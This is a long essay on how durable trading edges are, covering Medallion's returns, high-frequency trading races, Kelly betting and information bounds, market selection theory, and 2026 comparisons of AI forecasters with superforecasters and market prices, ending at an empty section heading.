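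The better manager could earn more by trading less. With $2.5 billion, the fund would beat the benchmark by 2.5 percent and gain $62.5 million, the most it could gain at any size. In the model, the manager trades with only that much and puts the rest in an index. At a fee of 1 percent, the fund then grows to $6.25 billion, and the fees come to $62.5 million, which is the entire gain. If investors conclude after a bad year that the manager's skill is 4 percent rather than 5, the best possible gain drops to $40 million and they withdraw more than a third of their money. It therefore makes sense for investors to chase past returns even though those returns won't last.

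The model predicts that investors should match the benchmark on average, which is too optimistic. Fama and Kenneth French found in 2010 that American stock funds, taken together, trailed it by about the amount of their costs. Many people evidently keep paying managers who have no skill. Still, the model gives a convincing reason why the gains from a scarce ability should go to the person who has it.

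### Medallion's small fund

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician James Simons, kept its best fund, Medallion, from growing too large by turning investors away. Before fees, Medallion returned an average of 66 percent a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The figures became public in a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman.

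A fund with no edge and no exposure to the market has about an even chance of a gain in any year. It would have 31 gains in a row about once in two billion attempts, so luck doesn't plausibly explain Medallion's returns, even though thousands of hedge funds have existed. Risk doesn't explain them either. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, found in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* that Medallion tended to do better when the market did worse. Investors usually accept a lower return for that kind of protection. He concluded that no theory of rational markets adequately accounts for the fund's record.

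Grossman and Stiglitz's model allows for high returns to research, but the ordinary researcher only recovers the cost. Renaissance held Medallion at about $10 billion in later years, and a 66 percent return on that is $6.6 billion a year. A firm with a few hundred employees is unlikely to need that much to cover its research. Medallion therefore seems to have had a real edge that competitors failed to copy for three decades.

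Renaissance could keep the fund at $10 billion only by paying out the profits. Cornell calculates that returns before fees compounded at 63.3 percent a year. At that rate, Medallion's initial $20 million or so would have grown to about $80 trillion by the end of 2018, roughly the value of all the world's listed shares. Medallion could earn that rate only because it didn't reinvest all its profits.

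Outsiders could no longer invest in Medallion after 2005. A book review from the CFA Institute calls access to the fund an extraordinary perk for employees and says the firm settled a lawsuit from a dismissed employee by giving him access. Renaissance also runs much larger funds for outsiders, which hold their positions for longer. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that Cornell called these funds' returns "relatively mundane". If the same firm can't repeat its success with more money, Medallion's edge probably depends on many short-term trades that can each absorb only a little. Alternatively, Renaissance may save its best ideas for its employees' own money. Both explanations imply that the ideas have limited capacity, since otherwise Renaissance wouldn't need to choose who benefits from them.

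### A race that starts again every minute

Profits from speed don't shrink the way profits from a published pattern do. When news moves the price of a share-index future, the standing offers to buy and sell the shares in that index are briefly out of date. Fast traders try to trade at the old prices while the dealers who posted those offers try to cancel them. The exchange handles one message at a time, so whoever's message arrives first succeeds.

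Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied these races using 43 days of messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary market data show only the winners, but the messages also include orders and cancellations that arrived too late. A typical share in the FTSE 100, Britain's main index of large companies, had about one race a minute. The most common races lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. The average prize was about half the smallest step by which a share's price can move, but the researchers estimated that races in shares around the world were worth about $5 billion a year in total. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 43 days of data in one country to the whole world.

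Traders have spent heavily on faster cables, microwave links and computers, but the races continue. In an earlier study, Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim compared a future on the S&P 500 index, which trades in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could profit from the gap. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, as traders got faster, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. That profit depends on how far the price jumps and how many shares are still on offer at the old price, and every new jump creates another chance to profit.

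Competition can still use up the profit, because firms have reason to keep spending on speed until it costs about as much as they expect to win. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders pay for research in a similar way. But six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins in London, so entry is not easy, and the leaders may keep a good part of what they take.

A trader faster than all the others could win every race, but its winnings would still be limited to that $5 billion or so, and dealers who never managed to cancel in time would widen their spreads. Budish and his co-authors would prefer to end the races by having exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second, then fill them at a single price. This edge has lasted because of how exchanges work, and the people who run them could remove it.

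Leading trading firms make far more than speed races alone could pay them. Jane Street, a New York firm that makes markets in exchange-traded funds, options and bonds, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, according to press reports of figures it gave its lenders. It passed that total within the first nine months of 2025. Part of this revenue covers the firm's costs and part compensates it for risk, so not all of it comes from an edge. Still, one private firm can take this much from the world's markets every year by combining small gains on an enormous number of trades.

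### From $35 to $2 million on Kalshi

Kalshi is an American exchange for contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens. In 2026, a founder of an AI forecasting company said his program had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports his claim without trading records. Founders whose programs lost money are also less likely to talk about their results at conferences.

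The sum is more plausible than it sounds. According to the post, a skilled person can also beat these markets, but needs hours to find a mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. At 200 markets a week for 30 weeks, an average profit of $333 per market would come to about $2 million. To earn that, the program needed to be somewhat better than the other bettors and to keep betting at that rate.

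The money multiplied by about 57,000, doubling roughly every two weeks. Another seven months at the same rate would have produced $114 billion. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar programs had started to compete with him. If his account is accurate, a percentage return far above Medallion's lasted well under a year.

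### Earning a living from edges that fade

The Kalshi program and Medallion both seem to have depended on many small opportunities. Medallion's owners kept finding more for thirty years and kept them secret. But other people can also learn from the trades themselves. Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* describes a trader who recognises when a large investor is selling clumsily and buys the shares until the price recovers. Each time the trader does this, the price falls less, and the pattern becomes harder for others to find in the data. If the trader buys too little or too slowly, somebody else may notice the remaining opportunity.

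In the newsletter's illustration, a trader can use a signal heavily, earning $1 million a year with a 50 percent chance each year that someone copies it, or lightly, earning $500,000 a year with a 20 percent chance. If copying ends the profit completely, heavy use lasts two years on average and earns $2 million, while light use lasts five years and earns $2.5 million, so a patient trader should forgo half of the yearly profit. If there is also a 20 percent chance each year that the pattern vanishes for some other reason, heavy use earns more on average, about $1.67 million compared with $1.39 million for light use, so a trader who expects an edge to disappear soon anyway has little reason to protect it.

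Popular strategies can also collapse suddenly. By August 2007, many computer-driven funds held similar positions, bought partly with borrowed money. When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest, who then had to sell too. Capital Gains points out that a trader can test a pattern like this only once. Before such a collapse, a crowded strategy may look better than it is, because new money flowing into it pushes prices in the direction the strategy predicts.

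A trader can avoid the crowd by staying small or by moving on early, but moving on requires another mispricing to trade. Kalshi keeps listing new contracts, and other bettors will misprice some of them. The future earnings of the founder's program depend on how often that happens, how much it can bet on each mistake before the price corrects, and how many of the mistakes his rivals find first.

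## Could a better forecaster end up with all the money?

A bettor who reinvests every win can build a fortune from a small advantage. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast the money can grow. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while others are still taking bets. If the wire never errs and the teams are evenly matched, the gambler should stake everything and will double his money every time. But if the wire is right only 60 percent of the time, staking everything on each bet will almost certainly ruin him. The average wealth of gamblers who bet this way rises by 20 percent a bet, but after 20 bets only about one in 27,000 has any money left.

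### How much to stake

Suppose a contract costs m dollars and pays $1 if some event happens. The true chance of the event is p, and the bettor knows it. A bettor who spends a fraction f of their wealth on the contract will have 1 − f + f/m times as much money if the event happens, and 1 − f times as much if it doesn't. As with Brennan and Lo's creatures, the winner in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

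p × ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is largest when f = (p − m)/(1 − m). Substituting that stake gives

growth rate = p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

Statisticians call this quantity the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the price. It is zero when the price is right and positive when the price is too high or too low, since the bettor can also bet against the event.

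At a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60 percent, the bettor stakes a fifth of their wealth on each bet, and their wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet. A 100,000-fold gain takes about 570 bets. If the true chance is 55 percent, the stake is a tenth, growth is about 0.5 percent per bet, and the same gain takes about 2,300 bets. Luck still matters a lot. After 570 bets at 60 percent, about one bettor in six has less than 850 times the starting sum, and about one in six has more than 11 million times.

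The bettor also has to know the true chance fairly accurately. Someone who puts it at 70 percent when it is really 60 is right that the contract is cheap, but Kelly's formula has them stake two-fifths of their wealth each time, and they slowly lose money. In general, the growth rate of a bettor using the formula is the relative entropy between the truth and the price, minus that between the truth and the bettor's belief. The bettor therefore makes money only if their belief is closer to the truth, by this measure, than the price is.

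Many gamblers therefore stake only part of what the formula recommends. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that this is the same as staking the full amount on a belief between one's own and the price. If the overconfident bettor halves the stake, the new stake is exactly what the formula recommends for a belief of 60 percent. Giving some weight to other people's beliefs is usually sensible. In one online forecasting contest the paper cites, the simple average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

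All these growth rates assume that the price stays at 50 cents whatever the bettor stakes. Someone who starts with $5,000 and a 60 percent chance of winning first stakes $1,000, and after 570 bets typically has about $500 million and wants to stake $100 million. If other people will take no more than $1,000 of each bet, the same skill earns at most $200 per bet on average, or $114,000 in total. Kelly mentions a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected payoff, and his winnings will grow by a steady sum instead of a steady percentage.

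### What a clue is worth

The gambler's growth rate has a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. The mutual information between a clue and an outcome is how much the clue reduces uncertainty about the outcome, on average. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (Barron and Cover, 1988) proves that a clue cannot raise the growth rate of an investor's wealth, measured in doublings per period, by more than the mutual information. Each bit can therefore at most double the investor's money. A wire that is right 60 percent of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, which corresponds to 2 percent growth per bet.

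Barron and Cover first show that an investor who uses the wrong probabilities loses no more growth than the relative entropy between the right probabilities and the wrong ones. An investor who hasn't seen the clue must use probabilities averaged over all possible clues. The mutual information is the relative entropy between the probabilities with and without the clue, averaged over all possible clues.

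A clue is often worth less than the limit. In Barron and Cover's example, one share keeps its value and another loses either a quarter or half of its value, with equal probability. Learning which loss is coming provides one bit of information but no money, because nobody should buy the second share in either case. The trader who always knew the direction of a share's daily move would learn about 250 bits a year. But daily moves are small, so without borrowing, the trader's money would multiply by about 20 in a year, which is only 4.3 doublings.

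The limit applies to any mind because mutual information depends on how the clue relates to the outcome, regardless of who reads it. A superintelligence with only the 60 percent wire could not grow its money faster than a human using Kelly's formula. It might find more clues, but for a yes-or-no event with even odds, all possible clues together provide at most one bit of information.

The bound leaves more room for better reasoning than it seems to, because it measures the gain over an investor who already draws the right conclusions from all other information. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents when public facts imply an 80 percent chance. Someone who interprets those facts correctly will grow their money by 21 percent per bet without any private information. The limit on this growth is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the price, which may be large if other traders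 reason badly.

A limit on how fast a trader's wealth can grow doesn't limit how large it can become, either. Thirty-three doublings turn $10,000 into about $86 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed shares in 2018. By Barron and Cover's measure, this takes only 33 bits of information, or 33 perfect forecasts of events with even odds. But long before the thirty-third bet, the bettor would run out of people with enough money to take the other side.

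### When the winner's money sets the price

Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a market where everyone uses Kelly's formula and no money enters or leaves. When an event happens, each bettor's wealth changes by a factor of belief divided by price. The total amount of money stays the same, so these factors, weighted by wealth, must average one. The price therefore equals the average belief, weighted by wealth:

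price = sum of (each bettor's share of the money × that bettor's belief)

Suppose that one forecaster knows the true chance is always 60 percent, while everyone else always believes it is 50.

| Forecaster's share of the money | Price | Growth of the forecaster's money per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 50 cents | 2.0% |
| 10% | 51 cents | 1.6% |
| 50% | 55 cents | 0.5% |
| 90% | 59 cents | 0.02% |

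A forecaster who starts with a millionth of the money typically owns half of it after about 690 bets and 99 percent after another 230. By then the price is almost exactly 60 cents and the edge has vanished. The table leaves out another advantage that growing richer may bring. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) argues that wealthier traders have more reason to pay for information because they can bet more on it.

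The same reasoning gives a limit on the total. Score each forecast by ln(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened, and add up the scores, so that a lower total is better. A bettor's final share of the money is the initial share multiplied by e^(market's score − bettor's score). Nobody can own more than all the money, so

market's score − best bettor's score ≤ ln(1 / best bettor's initial share)

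If the best bettor starts with a millionth of the wealth, the market's total forecasting error can never exceed the bettor's by more than 13.8 units, however many bets there are and even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The bettor gains from the market's extra error, and a gap of 13.8 units would multiply the bettor's money a millionfold, leaving the bettor with all the wealth.

In a closed market of this kind, the better forecaster ends up with nearly everything, but only if the other bettors keep betting on their own beliefs however often they lose. Suppose they lose confidence and cut their stakes to a tenth of what Kelly's formula recommends. A forecaster with 10 percent of the money then moves the price to 55 cents instead of 51, and gains about 0.5 percent per bet instead of 1.6. If the others stop betting, the forecaster keeps the winnings so far but wins no more. The model also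 assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, though someone with half the money would have good reason to bet less.

The bettor who takes all the money may still not be very accurate. Suppose the true chance is 52 percent, bettors with half the money believe it is 40 percent, and bettors with the other half believe it is 60 percent. The price starts at 50 cents, only two cents from the truth. The bettors who believe 60 percent are closer to the truth, so they gradually win all the money, and the price settles at 60 cents, eight cents too high. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this as a general problem in such models. The market loses the benefit of averaging opposite mistakes when all the money goes to the most accurate trader.

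### When accurate traders lose

Real investors spend some of their money and don't all use Kelly's formula. Economists have asked whether markets still move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs, an idea called the market selection hypothesis. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that accurate forecasters drive out the others if everybody is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome.

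*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why a better forecaster could end up with all the money. Traders give up money in outcomes they consider impossible in exchange for more money in those they consider likely. Someone who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance each time considers 600 occurrences in 1,000 trials almost impossible, and will sell claims on that outcome very cheaply. If the true chance is 60 percent, the actual count will be close to 600, and the accurate trader will hold the claims that pay out.

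Patience can outweigh accuracy, though. When traders' beliefs don't change, the one who survives has the highest value of

survival index = ln(β) − relative entropy between the truth and the trader's beliefs

Here β measures how much a trader values consumption in the next period compared with this one. A trader with Kelly's preferences spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period. Suppose one trader knows the true chance is 60 percent and spends 5 percent of their wealth each period, while another believes it is 50 percent and spends 2 percent. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.040, so the second trader eventually owns everything, and the price stays at 50 cents instead of the correct 60. If a superintelligent trader spent heavily on computers, that spending would slow its growth in the same way.

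*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, on when a trader's share of wealth must shrink to zero. The index for fixed beliefs doesn't depend on that theorem, because *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) derives it directly from the law of large numbers.

The 2008 survey also describes several situations where accuracy may not be enough. In one example, two traders can buy only one asset. One correctly expects it to double their money, and the other expects it to triple their money. The optimist saves more, so within ten periods the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 2 percent. The accurate trader could win by betting against the optimist's forecast, but this market offers no way to do that. Blume and Easley rightly call the example contrived, but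 real markets don't offer a bet on every outcome either. The index also changes if the economy grows without limit, because the way each trader's appetite for extra consumption falls with wealth then affects how much they save.

Selection is harder to analyse when traders have private information, because they can learn from prices. Mailath and Sandroni (2000) studied such an economy in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, and the survey reports that survival depended on the amount of noise as well as the quality of information. It also describes Emanuela Sciubba's work on a version of Grossman and Stiglitz's market, where uninformed traders survive when informed ones have to pay for research. That fits the 1980 result that ordinary researchers only earn back their costs.

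### Running out of money while being right

Kelly's formula is based only on how a bet finally pays out, but a trader has to stay in business until then. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks when the prices meet, and needs only 6,500 marks for deposits. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange demands another 5,000 marks. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss of 5,000 marks, even though the prices were certain to meet eventually.

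Most professional traders invest other people's money, which makes the problem worse. Their clients don't understand the strategy in detail, partly because the traders keep it secret to stop others copying it. When a position loses money, the clients can't tell bad luck from incompetence, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw some of their money, even though the trade has become more attractive.

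In a scaled-up version of Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, an asset will certainly be worth $100 million. Noise traders are too pessimistic about it, and its price is only $90 million even after funds spend all their $20 million on it. If the noise traders become more pessimistic, the price falls to about $76 million. The funds lose $3 million, and their clients withdraw another $0.6 million. The asset would now return 31 percent instead of 11, but the funds have to sell some of it.

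A trader with enough money of its own avoids these withdrawals, and Shleifer and Vishny expect funds with long reputations to suffer less from them. Medallion was well protected because it held only insiders' money. A new trader with an extraordinary but secret method would be more exposed, at least until it built up its own capital.

Even a trader whose clients never leave may have to sell before prices recover. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, built a model with two assets that pay the same certain dividend. One always costs $1, but the other's price depends on noise traders' opinions. Investors hold assets for only one period, so they risk having to sell when noise traders are pessimistic. Suppose half of the investors are noise traders whose estimates of the next price are right on average, but vary with a standard deviation of 10 cents.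 With interest at 5 percent and a risk-aversion parameter of 1, the second asset costs about 91 cents on average, and its price typically moves by about 5 cents either way. Accurate investors know that both assets pay the same dividends, but the risk of a low resale price keeps them from buying enough of the second to close the gap.

Noise traders who are too optimistic can earn a higher average return than accurate investors in this model, because they hold more of the risky asset. Blume and Easley object that a high average return doesn't guarantee survival, since a gambler who stakes everything on each bet can have one and still go broke. A follow-up paper by De Long and his co-authors argued that a lucky few could keep noise traders rich as a group while each one's share of wealth shrank. Blume and Easley show that this can't happen with a fixed number of traders, because if every member's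 share shrinks to nothing, the group's does too.

That is a sound objection to the follow-up paper, but real noise traders have another way to persist. In the 1990 model, a new generation arrives each period with new money, much as people start investing every year with money they earned elsewhere. A forecaster who wins all of today's noise traders' money can therefore still win money from tomorrow's.

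How much a better forecaster earns depends on what it can predict. A trader who never has to sell can buy the second asset at 91 cents and collect 5.5 percent a year instead of 5, whatever other traders think. Someone who could also predict the noise traders' opinions would earn far more by buying just before they became optimistic and selling just before they changed their minds. De Long and colleagues rule this out in their model by making those opinions random.

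## How much of the future can be forecast at all?

Real elections, wars and changes of mood are only partly random, unlike the noise traders' opinions in De Long and colleagues' model, and nobody knows how large the random part is. Irreducible uncertainty, which is whatever no forecaster could predict from the information available at the time, limits every trader's edge, however intelligent the trader.

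Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second is the forecaster's own error. For an event with a true chance of 60 percent, a perfect forecaster scores 0.24 on average and someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25. This small difference is the same advantage that let a Kelly bettor's money grow by 2 percent a bet.

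The size of the irreducible part is hard to establish because nobody observes p. An average score of 0.24 could come from a perfect forecaster facing events that are close to coin tosses, or from a poor forecaster facing events that a better one could have predicted.

### Are trained people already near the limit?

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will far outperform people in only a few real-world tasks. People lose to computers at chess because they calculate slowly, but speed matters much less for judging who will win an election. They think much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated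 tools.

They add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Poor calibration isn't minor for a trader, because overconfidence can turn a real edge into a loss.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. It would not expect evolution to have given people the lowest possible Brier scores. People also differ widely in skill, and better forecasters have repeatedly surpassed the best of an earlier period. An observer might have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at superforecasters (the small group of people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be unusually accurate) in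 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020.

This is a good reply, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how much forecasting error is irreducible. But past improvements don't show how much room for improvement is left, since each may be smaller than the last. The AI Futures Project itself says that the remaining room may not be large.

### Chaos and long-range plans

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, argued in 2022 that intelligence helps less the further ahead people plan. Large systems with many people in them are chaotic, so small differences grow until prediction fails. A sophisticated weather model easily beats the seasonal average for tomorrow, but for a day next year even a brilliant forecaster can only give the average. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a bigger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. They cite army test results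 for Swedish men, in which chief executives and politicians had lower cognitive scores than men in professions such as medicine and engineering.

The test results are weak evidence because companies choose chief executives for several qualities at once, which lowers their average on any one of them, and because the results cover only the human range. Critics also pointed out that economic growth and technology have followed trends for a very long time. Barak answered that simple rules already capture those trends, so more complicated reasoning adds little.

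Chaos sharply limits how much further ahead better measurements let us forecast. If a small error in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. But a natural gas trader who could forecast the weather 20 days further ahead than everyone else would have an enormous edge.

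A trader can also revise a forecast every day, and doesn't need to know what the world will look like in ten years. Barak and Edelman count choosing shares to maximise next week's return as a short-term task, and they expect AI to excel at such tasks. Their argument gives more reason to doubt that a superintelligence could pick the winning companies of 2050 than to doubt that it could trade well.

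### Football games and film takings

In 2010, Goel, Reeves and co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical errors were only about 3 percent smaller for sports and 6 percent smaller for box-office revenue. Daniel Reeves has since used the result to argue that if a crowd betting real money barely beats a simple formula, forecasting may have little room for improvement.

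The blogger Scott Alexander replied in August 2026, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, that the small percentages represent a large improvement. For football, the crudest model used only which team was playing at home. Adding the teams' win-loss records cut its error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market cut it by another 0.4. The market's improvement was therefore half as large as the improvement from knowing how good the two teams were. For films, the simple model already used the number of screens that would show the film and how often people searched for it online, so it could tell a Disney blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

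Sport is also a poor guide to other events, because leagues try to keep their games unpredictable. They use salary caps and player drafts to even out the teams, since few people would watch if the winner were obvious. To address this objection, Goel and his co-authors looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37 percent of their data. The markets' errors in these games were still only 2 to 4 percent smaller than those of the model that used wins and losses.

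Alexander is not convinced, because world events look much more predictable than football. The market's Brier score for sports was about 0.04 better than the score from answering 50 percent to every question. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat that baseline by about 0.13. The sports figures therefore can't serve as a general limit, but the comparison doesn't show how much better the professionals could have done.

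Share prices may be closer to football than to geopolitics in one respect. Traders make price changes hard to predict by acting on whatever they can foresee, much as leagues make games hard to predict by evening out the teams. In such a market, one would expect existing forecasting methods to differ little in accuracy. A small difference could mean that nothing is left to predict, or that all the methods lack the same information.

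### A rough guess at the ceiling

Alexander then made three guesses at how good the best possible AI forecaster could be, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Each guess assumes that AI's lead over the best people will match some earlier improvement. He then asked what probability each AI would give, on average, to events that a prediction market puts at 50 percent and that do happen. The last column of the table adds the probabilities a well-calibrated AI would have to give individual events to produce that average.

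| Assumed size of AI's lead over the best people | Highest score | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead of markets over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% |
| The lead of chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% | 26% or 74% |

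An average of 54 percent would be a large edge, even though it is only slightly above the market's 50. An AI would average about 54 if it correctly forecast 64 percent for half of the contracts priced at 50 percent and 36 percent for the other half, because it would have given 64 percent to most of the events that happened and 36 percent to the rest. At even odds, a Kelly bettor with these forecasts would gain about 4 percent a bet as long as the price didn't move. In the chess case, the gain would be about 13 percent.

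All of these figures are very speculative. Alexander says he guessed some of the scores and relied on AI for parts of the arithmetic. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic, which would lower the second ceiling from 65 to 45. More importantly, none of the three guesses measures irreducible uncertainty, and there is no reason why AI's lead over people should match a past improvement in football betting or chess. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people and a 30% chance that they will level off near them.

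### AI against expert forecasters in 2026

The main public comparison of AI with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that an AI system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the test used questions whose answers were already known, so the system may have come across the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and AI's yearly improvement at about 0.015, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

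It happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The p-value for the overall comparison was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. This is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

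Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and had hardly updated their forecasts. They had also answered different questions from the AI systems, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats.

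Metaculus avoids that problem by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots has scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams were equally accurate, and negative scores mean the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score per question |
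|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, which came out on December 1, is far too close to show that either side is better (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

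People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, during the summer Cup, a bot was in first place and four others were in the top ten. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, warns that these tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests, so the results don't prove that AI forecasters now match people. The autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

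The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. In October, Harford (2026) wrote in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the institute was still gathering them. By then the typical superforecaster and the best AI had nearly identical ForecastBench ratings, 68.9 and 68.8, on a scale where answering 50 percent to everything earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Ordinary people averaged 62.8.

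In November, Alexander concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. "Equals" is the safer word for Metaculus's teams, but AI has clearly improved, since the professionals were winning easily a year and a half ago. The evidence comes mostly from short-range questions with clear answers. In the institute's tests about a year ago, AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

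### Matching the experts without beating the price

An AI that forecasts as well as a superforecaster may still have no edge over a market price, because even a very good forecaster usually does worse than the average forecast of a large group.

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests. ForecastBench's scoring uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters had seen. The due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, which puts the forecasters at a disadvantage, but it is the right comparison for a trader, who has to buy at today's price.

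Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Taken alone, each did significantly better than the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus thinks it fair to read these results without the correction, because others had singled out both entries beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose reputation came from earlier contests, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it already led the same leaderboard.

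So the July and August findings are compatible. The institute tested whether AI differed from the superforecasters, while Dominus tested whether each differed from the price. Both may be slightly better than the price, but there were too few questions to prove it. The superforecasters' result covers only 57 resolved market questions and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.017 Brier points. Reducing the margin to 0.005 would take roughly 650 questions. Yet an advantage of 0.005, too small to detect with 57 questions, would let a Kelly bettor's money grow by about 1 percent a bet at even odds, enough to make someone rich over many bets.

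A forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still have an edge. Suppose the price is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, an AI's forecast is typically wrong by 12, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two is then typically wrong by about 8 points, so a trader who used both could profit. This works only if the AI's forecast contains information that the price doesn't reflect.

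Ordinary language models seem to know little of that kind. When ForecastBench ran its own models without showing them the price, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always answering 50 percent. With the price, they scored 68.1. Dominus calculates that they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price, so their reasoning made the forecasts worse. A preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reached a similar conclusion across 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that larger models did no better. Superforecasters did add information in the one round with human data.

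The specialised systems may be better. According to Astral Codex Ten, a bot from the company Preseen beat every human in a Metaculus finance contest, and another company's founder said that his AI was beating the stock market by 25 percent. The post acknowledges that those returns could be luck. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI only matched the market in predicting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Large interest rate markets are probably much harder to beat than the small Kalshi contracts on which $35 reportedly became $2 million.

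### What a plateau would show

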